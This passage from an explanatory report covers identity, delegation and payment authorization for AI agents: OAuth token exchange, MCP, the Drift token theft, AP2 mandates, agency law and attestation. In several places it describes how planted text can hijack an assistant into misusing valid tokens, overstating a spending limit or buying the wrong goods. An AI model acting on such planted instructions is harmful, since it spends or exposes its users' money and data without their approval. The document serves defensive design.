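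Cequence similarly advises websites to judge software by its behavior and save the strictest checks for payments and account changes. For example, it considers software abusive if it visits only the sign-in page and fails every time, whatever name it uses. Cequence sells this kind of analysis, but its own sample supports concentrating on a few actions. Of 281,627 agent visits in mid-October, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products. About one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account, which are the actions where an impostor could do real damage.

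Asking a customer to confirm an action works only if the request reaches the customer. The agent on the telecom carrier's websites completed multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Customers may have passed the codes along, or the agent may have been able to read them. If an airline texts a code before sending a refund to a new card, an assistant with access to the customer's messages could enter the code without her seeing the text.

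## Delegation tokens: showing on whose behalf an agent acts

When an AI assistant logs in to an airline account with the customer's password, the airline cannot tell its actions from hers, and she cannot shut it out without changing the password. A delegation token is a short-lived credential that names both the customer and the assistant. It lets the airline give the assistant less access than the customer has, record its actions separately and end its access without affecting hers.

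*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation, a login standards body, calls an agent logging in as its user impersonation and says delegated authority should replace it. But impersonation is convenient, and *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, says people already commonly give agents their personal and work passwords. It warns that consumers will keep doing so unless the secure method is also the easy one.

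### How OAuth grants access without a password

OAuth 2.0, which people already use to let one app read their calendar in another, is the usual starting point. The airline would run an authorization server, which issues tokens, and a booking service, which accepts them. A cancellation would begin like this:

1. The travel app sends the customer's browser to the airline's own login page and states the scope it wants, such as reading and cancelling bookings.
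2. The customer logs in there, so the app never sees her password, and approves the scope.
3. The authorization server sends her browser back to the app with a one-time code.
4. The app authenticates itself to the authorization server and trades the code for an access token.
5. The assistant attaches the token to its requests to the booking service.

The code in step 3 passes through the browser, where other software might intercept it. An extension called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes a stolen code useless. The app picks a random secret and sends only a fingerprint of it in step 1. In step 4 the app must send the secret itself, which someone who stole the code would not have.

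Access tokens often expire within an hour. For longer jobs, the app may also get a refresh token, which it can trade for new access tokens while the customer is away.

The finished token shows that the customer logged in and approved this scope for this app, but not that she wanted every action the scope allows.

### One cancellation through two agents

Suppose the assistant passes the job to a specialist refund agent that another company runs. The assistant's own token, in simplified form, contains these fields:

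```
{
  "iss": "https://login.airline.example",
  "aud": "https://bookings.airline.example",
  "sub": "customer-8841",
  "client_id": "travelapp-assistant",
  "scope": "bookings.read bookings.cancel",
  "exp": 1796472600
}
```

The authorization server (`iss`, the issuer) signs the token so that any alteration can be detected. The `aud` (audience) field names the service that may accept the token, and `exp` gives its expiry time. The `sub` (subject) field identifies the customer, and `client_id` identifies the assistant. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a July draft submitted to the IETF by engineers from companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, recommends this arrangement for agents.

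The assistant could simply hand its token to the refund agent. But the airline would then record the refund agent's actions as the assistant's, and the refund agent could read all of the customer's bookings. Token exchange, which the IETF standardized in 2020 as RFC 8693, avoids both problems. The assistant sends the authorization server its own token, as evidence of the customer's authority, and an identity credential from the refund agent. It also asks for a narrower scope. If the server's policy allows the handover, it issues a new token:

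```
{
  "iss": "https://login.airline.example",
  "aud": "https://bookings.airline.example",
  "sub": "customer-8841",
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "travelapp-assistant" }
  },
  "scope": "bookings.cancel",
  "exp": 1796472600
}
```

The customer is still the subject. The outer `act` (actor) field names the agent now using the token, and the inner one names the agent that acted before it. If the server leaves out `act`, as RFC 8693 allows, the token names only the customer, and the refund agent is impersonating her.

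When the refund agent asks to cancel booking K7Q2ZX, the booking service checks that:

- the airline's authorization server signed the token and it has not expired;
- the token's audience is this booking service;
- the scope includes cancelling;
- the booking belongs to customer-8841;
- the airline's rules allow this refund agent to act for a customer.

The last check covers only the current actor. RFC 8693 treats earlier actors as informational only, and services are not to base access decisions on them. An airline that wanted to refuse any request an unknown agent had handled earlier would have to go beyond the standard.

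The booking service may then need a separate payment service to return the money. Kasselman and colleagues advise against passing the access token along inside the airline, because someone who found it in a log could use it for a different cancellation. The booking service can trade it for a transaction token, which covers a single operation:

```
{
  "txn": "97053963",
  "sub": "customer-8841",
  "scope": "refund",
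  "tctx": { "booking": "K7Q2ZX", "amount": "240.00" },
  "exp": 1796472120
}
```

The payment service compares the booking and amount in the token with the refund it is about to make, so someone who stole the token could not raise the amount or use it to start another transaction.

The customer approved the assistant, but she may never have heard of the refund agent. The airline's server accepted the handover under its own policy, and every later check would succeed even if she would have objected. To address this, the airline could show her the refund agent's name and ask for her approval before the handover.

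### Where an agent gets its own identity

Token exchange works only if the refund agent has its own credential. South and colleagues propose three linked tokens. The customer's identity token comes from an ordinary login. An agent identity token contains a unique identifier and a description of the agent, including its capabilities and limitations. A delegation token connects the two and states what the agent may do, in which context and for how long. In their telemedicine example, the agent's token would have shown the portal that the agent could not process video, and the portal could have requested human review of the recording. But as with agent cards, the description is only as reliable as whoever vouches for it.

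South and colleagues also propose issuing separate credentials for work and personal tasks, so that services could stop an assistant from using work documents to fill in personal forms. A service can refuse a work credential for a personal account, but it will have more trouble detecting that an assistant with the right credential is entering information from a work document.

Kasselman and colleagues take their identities from existing practice in data centers. They treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs access to other programs. Many companies already give workloads identities automatically through a system called SPIFFE. The refund agent's might be:

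```
spiffe://refunds.example/agents/cancellations
```

When the agent starts, its operator's platform checks evidence such as which software is running and where. The platform then issues a credential that ties the agent's identifier to a key, and replaces the credential before it expires, so no employee has to paste a permanent secret into a file. The draft calls fixed API keys unsuitable for agents.

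It also forbids giving the language model any credentials. The program around the model attaches the token to each request, so text planted by an attacker cannot make the model reveal it. A hijacked model can still send that program requests that misuse the token.

Workload identity fits best inside one company, where the same administrators run the agents and the services. The airline does not control refunds.example. Under the draft, the refund agent obtains a signed grant from an authorization server on its own side and presents it to the airline's server, which then issues a token. The airline must decide in advance whose grants it will accept. Business partners can arrange this by contract, but it is much harder for a personal agent running on somebody's laptop.

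*Identity Management for Agentic AI* similarly finds that current OAuth works well within a single organization while the user is present, but less well when an agent crosses between organizations or works unattended. It also discusses agents that serve a team in a shared chat channel. Each member may have different permissions, but a token's `sub` field names one person, and no popular protocol supports an agent with several principals at once.

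### The Model Context Protocol and NIST's project

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced to connect AI models to outside tools and data, began without authentication. Its developers later adopted OAuth 2.1, a revision of OAuth that makes PKCE mandatory. The 2025 versions of the specification left authorization optional, but a server that used it over the web could accept only tokens issued for that server and could not forward a client's token to another service. If an airline's MCP server forwarded customers' tokens to a hotel partner, for example, anyone who broke into the partner's systems might be able to use those tokens to cancel flights.

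These rules cover the connection between the agent and the MCP server. In October 2025, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* reported that MCP had not fully standardized how the server should log in to a service such as Salesforce or GitHub on the agent's behalf, so developers often wrote their own solutions. Ibrahim and Li (2026) add in *Overlaying Governance* that OAuth 2.1 handles delegation and scope exactly as OAuth 2.0 did. A company that adopts MCP therefore still has to design its own handovers between agents.

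MCP servers also had trouble identifying clients. MCP let any program register itself with a server and receive a `client_id`, which made connecting easy but created large numbers of anonymous clients. Alternatively, a client can use as its identifier a web address where its developer describes the client. The airline then knows which domain is responsible, as it does with a signed web request.

NIST is still planning its work on agents. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the description of a November 10 conference session, says that the February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues received more than 600 formal responses. It also refers to a planned project that would demonstrate how to identify, authenticate and authorize agents. The project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), offers a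 summary of the comments and lists a draft project description among the next steps.

Meanwhile, NIST's August blog post recommends building on OAuth and SPIFFE. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on October 27. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines to help organizations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that NIST issued them with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The guidelines apply to human users' tokens as much as to agents'. An attack the year before had shown why companies needed them.

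### The Drift theft and tokens that work for anyone

Drift is a sales chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many of them connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, and Drift's owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for these connections. In August 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that thieves had used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The thefts ran from as early as August 8 through at least August 18. The thieves then searched the data for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active Drift tokens on August 20.

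Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, found that the intruders had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. These were bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so the intruders didn't need anyone's Salesforce password.

A key-bound token works only with a private key. In one method, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the agent creates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every request, the agent signs a small proof containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks the signature, confirms that the key matches the one in the token, and refuses a proof it has already received. A thief who copies only the token cannot produce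 a new proof.

Whether this would have stopped the Drift theft depends on where Salesloft would have kept the keys. If they had been stored with the tokens, the intruders could have taken both. If they had been in hardware that can use a key without ever releasing it, the intruders could have signed proofs only while they had access to Drift's systems, and Salesloft could have stopped them by locking them out. Kasselman and colleagues recommend such hardware where it is available but do not require it.

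Shorter access token lifetimes would have given only limited protection, because a thief who also holds a usable refresh token can keep obtaining new access tokens. Narrower scopes might have helped more. The thieves searched support cases, sales records and user lists, and a website chatbot probably didn't need to export all of these in bulk.

### Turning a vague request into a scope

A narrow scope requires someone to work out what the agent needs. If the customer tells her assistant, "Get me out of the Lisbon trip as cheaply as you can," she hasn't said whether it may move the flight, pay a fee or send the airline a doctor's letter. Kasselman and colleagues expect the agent to translate such a request into permissions before it asks for a token, but they don't explain how in their draft.

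Ordinary scopes such as `bookings.cancel` are too coarse for this, because they cover every booking the customer has. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the app ask for something more precise:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "booking",
  "identifier": "K7Q2ZX",
  "actions": ["read", "cancel"],
  "refund_to": "original card"
}]
```

This format can express a precise limit but cannot choose one. Zhou and Zhang argue that the choice should begin with the plan, because a permission can be essential to one plan and unnecessary for the task. They write A(π) for the permissions that a plan π requires and G for the permissions the user has already granted. The agent should look for a good enough plan whose permissions all lie within G:

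```
A(π) ⊆ G
```

With the grant above, the customer's assistant might compare these plans:

| Plan | Permissions it needs | Within the grant? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel for a partial refund | Read and cancel K7Q2ZX | Yes |
| Move the flight to another date | Change K7Q2ZX and pay the fare difference | No |
| Apply for a medical waiver | Read K7Q2ZX and send the airline a doctor's letter | No |

The assistant can cancel immediately. If the partial refund is too small to be acceptable, it has to ask the customer for more authority. Comparing plans is harder when the cheapest is also the most intrusive, and the formula can't be used to determine whether $100 is worth disclosing an illness.

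The assistant may not know any of this until it has read the fare rules. Zhou and Zhang therefore suggest authorizing exploration separately. The customer first lets the assistant read the booking, and the assistant then returns with a specific proposal. This seems the best choice for anything expensive or irreversible, although she has to make a second decision.

Other researchers want software to reduce the number of decisions. South and colleagues propose translating instructions in ordinary language into structured rules that people can inspect. One system surveyed by Zhou and Zhang selects a token's scope by how closely the available permissions match the meaning of the task. Another, Conseca, derives its rules only from context its designers have marked as trusted, so a web page the agent reads later cannot change them. But a model that misinterprets the task can choose the wrong scope,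 and the resulting token will still be valid. Model-written scopes are safer if a person or fixed rules must approve them.

People are also unreliable reviewers if agents ask too often. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* predicts that users will face thousands of requests and approve many by reflex. NIST's blog post compares this to attacks in which a thief with a stolen password triggers login prompts until the tired victim taps "approve".

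If the assistant shows its own confirmation box, the airline has only the assistant's report that the customer tapped yes. Kasselman and colleagues want the authorization server to contact her directly, for example with a notification on her phone, and to record her answer.

### Keeping authority from growing along the chain

When an agent passes on part of its authority, the new token should allow no more than the old one, a restriction called attenuation. With token exchange, the authorization server can enforce attenuation by comparing the requested scope with the existing one, but this requires a call to the server for every handover.

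Macaroons, a type of token that researchers at Google introduced in 2014, let an agent narrow its own token without contacting anyone. They use HMAC, a function that computes a fingerprint of a text with a secret key. The airline starts with a secret key K, and each new restriction uses the previous fingerprint as its key:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "customer-8841, bookings")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "only booking K7Q2ZX")
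s2 = HMAC(s1, "refund at most $300")
```

The airline gives the assistant the first line's text and s0. The assistant adds two restrictions and passes the refund agent all three texts with s2, but not s0 or s1. The refund agent can add a third restriction in the same way. To remove the $300 limit, it would need s1, which it cannot work out from s2. The airline knows K, so it can recompute the whole chain and compare the result with the value it receives. A plain macaroon is still a bearer token, and it doesn't record which agents handled it unless they add that information.

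Attenuation limits each token separately, so several tokens together can still permit more than the user authorized. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorizes an agent to buy one item. That agent delegates to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one, and the user gets two items even though both agents obey their limits. A shared record can prevent this if agents must reserve an item in it before buying. Checking and reserving must happen in a single step so that two agents cannot both take the last one.

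Restrictions can also disappear when one system translates them for another. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the credential gives general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly accepts the credential and cannot detect that the agent isn't allowed to write to Bob.

Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, think authority should not be fixed inside tokens at all. They would instead store each delegation as a link in a live database connecting users, agents and resources. A link can carry conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware", which the system checks at each request. The design works on top of an organization's existing access rules, so an employee's AI assistant can inherit some of her document permissions without anyone rewriting those rules. Ibrahim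 and Li support the design with formal proofs and measure the time it adds on large synthetic databases. These tests can show whether the checks are fast enough, but not whether users would set up sensible delegations.

A live database suits a company that runs both the agents and the documents. When two companies are involved, the airline would have to check the travel app's records before each cancellation, or vice versa, and an outage at one would stop the other. Tokens avoid this dependence because the airline can check them by itself, but they remain valid even when circumstances change.

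### Revoking a delegation while agents are still working

At noon the assistant receives a token valid for ten minutes. By 12:03, when the customer changes her mind about Lisbon, the assistant has already passed the job to the refund agent. Stopping the assistant doesn't stop the refund agent, because the refund agent has its own token.

Kasselman and colleagues rely mainly on short token lifetimes, which they describe as an alternative to explicit revocation. This works only if agents can't extend a delegation by exchanging tokens. Suppose each exchange gives the next agent a token that lasts ten minutes. The assistant's token expires at 12:10, but an exchange just before then produces one that lasts until almost 12:20, and a further exchange extends the authority to almost 12:30. In general, a chain of n agents with tokens of lifetime L can make a delegation last nearly n × L. If no token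 may outlast the one it came from, they all expire by 12:10. Even then, the refund agent can cancel the flight for seven minutes after the customer changes their mind.

The booking service can react sooner by asking the authorization server whether a token is still active each time an agent presents it. This catches the revocation at 12:03 if the server has linked the refund agent's token to the customer's original approval, but it adds a delay to each request. The server can instead send a notice when something changes. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework for this, and they require services that receive a notice to stop using any token or stored decision it affects. Notices create less traffic than checking every request, but a service that has not subscribed, or that misses a notice, will keep accepting the token.

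Revocation should also stop only what the customer intended to stop. Her husband, for example, may be using the same refund agent for his own ticket. VERA, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, treats delegations as links in a graph and removes only the link the user withdrew. A shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent chain of authorization still leads to it.

None of these methods can undo a request that the airline has already carried out. Zhou and Zhang pay particular attention to requests whose outcome is unknown. If the refund agent sent the cancellation at 12:02 and the connection failed before the reply arrived, revoking the agent's token prevents another attempt, but someone still has to ask the airline whether the first one succeeded.

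If the customer still wants to cancel, a retry could lead the airline to compensate them twice. Services usually avoid repeating an operation by giving every attempt at it the same identifier. A fixed program will send the identical request again, but an agent may respond to the failure with a new plan, such as asking for a travel voucher instead. The airline's duplicate check would treat the voucher request as a different operation, and the customer could end up with both a refund and a voucher for the same flight.

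## Signed payment mandates: showing that a purchase was approved

When an agent cancels a booking, the airline that issued the delegation token also checks it. In a purchase, the parties have less evidence to rely on. Suppose a customer asks her assistant to buy running shoes for no more than $200. The shop has to send goods at the request of software it may never have dealt with, and her bank has to pay the shop. A token that allows the assistant to "make purchases" would cover a pair of shoes at $199, the same pair at $900, or a television. The shop needs evidence that she approved these shoes at this price, and the bank needs evidence that she approved paying this amount to this shop. Both may need that evidence again if she later disputes the charge.

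On an ordinary shopping site, the customer sees the final price and presses the buy button herself. Several payment schemes try to replace that step with a signature.

### How Google's protocol ties approval to a cart

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed documents, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the customer is buying and goes to the shop. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the credential provider (the wallet or other service that supplies the customer's means of payment) and sometimes to the card network.

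If the customer is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The assistant fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of the items and prices.
2. The assistant drafts both mandates and passes them to a trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls, such as a page in a wallet app.
3. The customer reviews the purchase there and approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then has both mandates signed.
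4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token.
5. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate against the cart it signed, and its payment processor checks that the payment token belongs to that cart.
6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain the same fingerprint of the shop's signed cart:

```
F = fingerprint(cart signed by the shop)

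Checkout Mandate:   checkout_hash  = F
Payment Mandate:    transaction_id = F
```

If the shop raises the price from $199 to $219 after she approves, the new cart has a different fingerprint and neither mandate matches it. For the same reason, a thief who copies the Payment Mandate cannot use it to pay for another cart.

In step 3, AP2 allows the trusted surface to sign with a credential that an outside issuer gave the customer. It also allows the company behind the assistant to sign with its own key after obtaining her consent. The second arrangement is easier to set up, but the shop then has only the company's assurance that she consented.

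### Buying the shoes while the customer is away

If the shoes are sold out, there is no final cart for the customer to approve, so she approves limits instead. AP2 calls these open mandates. The ones below adapt a sample in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, in which an agent pays $199 for sneakers under a $200 limit:

```
Open Checkout Mandate
  items       one pair: RUN-W9-BLUE or RUN-W9-RED
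  shops       shoes.example
  agent key   QpSy...
  expires     23:00 tonight

Open Payment Mandate
  amount      at most 20000 US cents
  payees      shoes.example
  reference   fingerprint of the open Checkout Mandate
  agent key   QpSy...
  expires     23:00 tonight
```

When the shoes are back in stock, the assistant fills a cart and signs the two final, or closed, mandates with its key. The shop and the credential provider each receive an open mandate and the matching closed one. Like key-bound tokens, open mandates are useless to a thief without the assistant's key.

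Here is how three carts would fare:

| | Cart A | Cart B | Cart C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Blue shoes | Blue shoes and socks | Blue shoes |
| Total | $199 | $197 | $219 |
| Shop's check of the items | Pass | Fail: socks are not on the list | Pass |
| Credential provider's check of the amount | Pass | Pass | Fail: over $200 |
| Result | Purchase | Refusal | Refusal |

The shop is responsible for refusing the socks, but it would profit from selling them. The credential provider would not normally catch them, because it receives the cart's fingerprint, not its contents. The limit on items therefore helps against a dishonest shop mainly in a later dispute, when the customer can compare the shop's signed cart with her open mandate. The limits on price and payee are stronger because the credential provider checks them before it releases any money.

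The limits also need to be written carefully. AP2 defines the maximum amount in whole cents, but one example in its documentation gives it as 100.50. Two programs that read such a number differently would enforce different limits. The list of items needs product codes, so it cannot express a request like "comfortable shoes for a beginner". A shop that is unsure whether it can meet a request may require the customer to come back and confirm.

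AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which planted text redirects a language model, and it treats every agent as a possible attacker. The limits are meant to contain the damage. A hijacked assistant could still buy the pair she would have liked less, but it couldn't spend $900.

### Using one approval twice

An assistant with a mandate to buy one pair of shoes should not be able to use it to buy two. AP2 forbids the assistant to sign a second closed mandate under the same open one unless it has received a signed rejection of the first. Credential providers, networks and payment processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to. Much of the protection thus depends on the assistant's own software, even though AP2 treats the assistant as a possible attacker. To address this, AP2 says that ordinary code, outside the language model, should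 control the signing key.

In February 2026, before version 0.2 added some defenses against replay, eBay researchers examined the problem in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul et al., 2026). The paper considers honest mistakes as well as theft. Agents retry failed requests and run tasks in parallel, and their mandates can end up in debugging logs where others may copy them. The researchers built a verifier that sits between agents and shops and adds two checks to the usual ones for signature and expiry.

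The first check ties a mandate to its context. The signed mandate contains a fingerprint of four facts, which the verifier recomputes from the incoming request:

```
context = SHA-256(task, agent, shop, scope)
```

The second check ensures that each mandate is used only once. Each mandate has a one-time value, and the verifier looks for that value in a register and records it in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests cannot both pass.

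In simulations with 5,000 requests, a verifier that checked only signature and expiry stopped none of the attacks, while the full version stopped all of them and rejected no honest requests. Testing the checks separately showed why both are necessary:

| Verifier | Same mandate sent twice | Mandate redirected to another task or shop |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepts | Accepts |
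| With context check | Accepts | Rejects |
| With single-use check | Rejects | Accepts |
| With both | Rejects | Rejects |

The perfect score was to be expected, since the test used exactly the attacks that the added checks exclude by design. The timing result is more useful. At 10,000 requests a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds, mostly for checking the signature, which any verifier has to do even without the added checks.

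Lan and colleagues' memory figure is too low because each of their tests lasted only ten seconds. They reported a peak of about 12 megabytes even when the register was set to keep values for 300 seconds, but in ten seconds it never held more than 100,000 values. At the same rate, a 60-second window would hold 600,000 values and need about 72 megabytes, which is still easily manageable.

They acknowledge that their verifier cannot help when someone manipulates a legitimate agent into using a valid mandate for the wrong purpose. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on that problem in version 0.2. It lists 48 threats and rates eight as high. It still includes replay, but rates it medium. Most of the high-rated threats involve manipulating what surrounds a mandate, such as product data and the tools an agent calls, rather than forging the mandate itself.

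### What the Visa and Mastercard schemes prove

The Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa launched in October 2025, helps a shop recognize legitimate shopping agents. An agent signs its web requests much as in Web Bot Auth. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that the shop checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, so Visa vouches for the agent. The request indicates whether the agent intends to browse or buy and whether the customer already has an account with the shop. It can also carry payment data.

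Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* claim that checking the signature ensures that "the request, and thus the agent, is authentic, unaltered", but the claim about the agent doesn't follow. Planted text can change what an agent is trying to buy, and the agent will still sign its requests. The agent also supplies the stated intention to buy, so that statement is not evidence that the customer approved anything.

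Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them special payment credentials. Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* calls these Agentic Tokens and says they protect card data and allow controls on individual transactions. Mastercard and Google developed a separate standard for proving the customer's approval. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes a chain of signed credentials showing that an agent stayed within the scope a human delegated. According to Legal Context Protocol, a third-party site, the card's issuer first signs a credential that ties the customer to the card and lasts about a year, and the customer then signs the limits for the agent.

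| Scheme | What a valid check shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent that Visa approved sent this request | Whether the customer approved this cart |
| Mastercard's Agentic Tokens | The payment fits the controls on this token | Whether these are the goods she wanted |
| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | The purchase fits limits signed by the customer or on her behalf | Whether she understood the limits |

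A shop could use all three, since they answer different questions.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is now developing both approval standards. On April 28, 2026, it announced that Google had donated AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is turning them into specifications. That makes a standard acceptable to both networks more likely, though smaller payment companies might wonder how much say they will have.

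There is little evidence that signed payment mandates are in use. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own for testing. AlgeriaTech, a regional news site, reported that authenticated agent transactions were already live on Mastercard's network in Southeast Asia, but the number of transactions is unclear. Verifiable Intent is still a draft (version 0.1).

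### Checking a company's authority just before payment

A mandate records what someone approved at one moment. In a company, the approver may since have changed jobs, or other payments may have used up the budget. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, propose checking both again immediately before the money moves. Their design keeps a versioned record of who may act for the organization, for what purpose and up to what amount. A payment can proceed only if it passes ten tests, of which these matter most:

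```
may pay =  authority is valid under the current record
      AND  status information is recent enough
      AND  the amount is reserved
      AND  the required people have approved
      AND  the payment matches the approved fingerprint
      AND  the one-time credential is unused
```

In their example, a finance director named Jane may approve payments of up to $100,000, but those above $25,000 need a second approver. She lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent pays a $3,800 invoice without asking anyone. Later it submits two $4,000 payments at once, when only $5,000 of the monthly limit remains. The system reserves the money for one payment before issuing the credential, so the other fails.

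A $50,000 invoice from a new vendor goes to Jane and a second approver. Their approval covers that payment without raising the agent's limits. If a fraudster changes the vendor's bank account after Jane approves, the payment's fingerprint changes and her approval no longer applies. If the reply to a payment request is lost, the system has to find out whether the payment went through before it tries again.

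All five authors are executives of ChainIT, the company behind the design, and the paper reports no measurements. Existing payment networks do not generally accept the one-time credential, so a bank or an intermediary would have to enforce it, and a payment that took another route would not be checked. The system also relies on the company's records, so if nobody enters Jane's departure, her authority remains current. Even so, reserving money and rechecking authority are sensible precautions that a company could adopt without the rest of the scheme.

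### Approving without reading

Every one of these approvals depends on a person looking at a screen, and the signature is just as valid if they tap without paying attention. People often pay little attention. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app.

Reading the approval screen may not protect the user either. In one scenario by Aviv and colleagues, a user wants to spend at most $50 on a camera but approves a ceiling of $80 because the merchant's explanation makes the extra $30 look like a routine margin. This can happen even when the screen shows all the terms. The merchant then charges $80, and every signature is valid.

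Asking for approval less often should help. An open mandate replaces many prompts with one, and Blackburn and colleagues interrupt a person only when a payment exceeds the agent's standing limits. But each remaining approval then covers more, so a careless one can do more harm. Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, point out when the mandate doesn't restrict the payee, and reject a maximum above the customer's limit. The last rule seems the most promising because it doesn't depend on the customer's attention. It works only if she enters her limit on the trusted surface herself, since a hijacked assistant reporting it for her can falsely report $80.

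### Who bears the loss

AP2's receipts and mandates can show what each party signed, but the specification leaves dispute handling to others. Blackburn and colleagues likewise state that their records do not settle liability by themselves. Liability depends on contracts, the card networks' rules and the law, including agency law, which governs when one party's acts bind another.

Agency law distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has told it, that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that it may act, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. Suppose the customer tells a human assistant to spend no more than $150 on shoes but signs a letter telling the shop the limit is $200. If the assistant pays $199, he has no actual authority, but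 the shop can rely on the letter, so the customer has to pay. She may have a claim against the assistant. If he pays $219, the shop can't rely on the letter, because the price is over the limit it gives.

A signed mandate could serve the same purpose as the letter by establishing what the shop may reasonably believe. An agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it, because the shop's belief has to be based on something the principal said or did. A mandate that the assistant's company signed without asking the customer would therefore be much weaker evidence against her than one she signed herself.

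In the United States, these concepts affect who pays for a disputed charge. The Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50. Use is unauthorized if the person making the charge lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit. Debit cards are riskier for consumers. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, the federal rule for electronic transfers, a consumer who gives someone her card and permission to use it is liable even if that person exceeds the permission, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Both rules concern persons, and it is unclear how they apply to software.

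The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Perplexity's shopping assistant in August. State laws based on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allow programs to form contracts even if no human reviewed the terms. If a program is only a tool, its acts are the customer's own, so she may find it harder to argue that it exceeded its authority.

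Courts and legislatures have been unsympathetic to businesses that blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

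Contracts made by mistake are harder to resolve. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but the developer of a shopping agent cannot know in advance which shoes it will choose or what price it will accept.

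## Hardware attestation: showing what software an agent runs

A shop that receives a signed AP2 mandate cannot tell whether the assistant's company kept the signing key out of the language model's control, because a signature shows who holds the key but not which program is using it. The signatures would still be valid if the company had switched to a cheaper model or an intruder had added a line to the assistant's standing instructions. Remote attestation tries to solve this problem by letting someone elsewhere check hardware-signed evidence of the software a computer has loaded.

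### How a machine reports what it has loaded

If the airline wanted to know what software the customer's assistant was running, the check would go like this:

1. As the assistant's machine loads the software, the processor computes its fingerprint, or hash. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The airline sends a fresh random number.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the random number. It uses a key that the software cannot read.
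4. The airline checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the processor's key back to the chip's maker.
5. The airline compares the measurement with a list of known values for approved software.

The random number stops an operator from replaying an old report.

The IETF's general design for attestation, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), splits the airline's work between two roles. The assistant's machine, the "attester", produces evidence. A "verifier" appraises the evidence and passes its result to the "relying party", which decides whether to deal with the attester. The airline could do both jobs, but the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* describes it as unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise such complex evidence. The verifier needs endorsements, which support the claim that the hardware is genuine,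 and reference values, which are the known measurements in step 5.

A measurement taken when a program loads would not show what is running a minute later if the cloud company's staff could change the program in memory. A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is meant to prevent such changes. The processor isolates the enclave from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and encrypts its memory. Running software this way is called confidential computing. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Large models usually run on graphics chips, so NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode too. The graphics chip proves its identity and which firmware it runs to the protected virtual machine, and the two encrypt everything that passes between them.

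### Which parts of an agent can be measured

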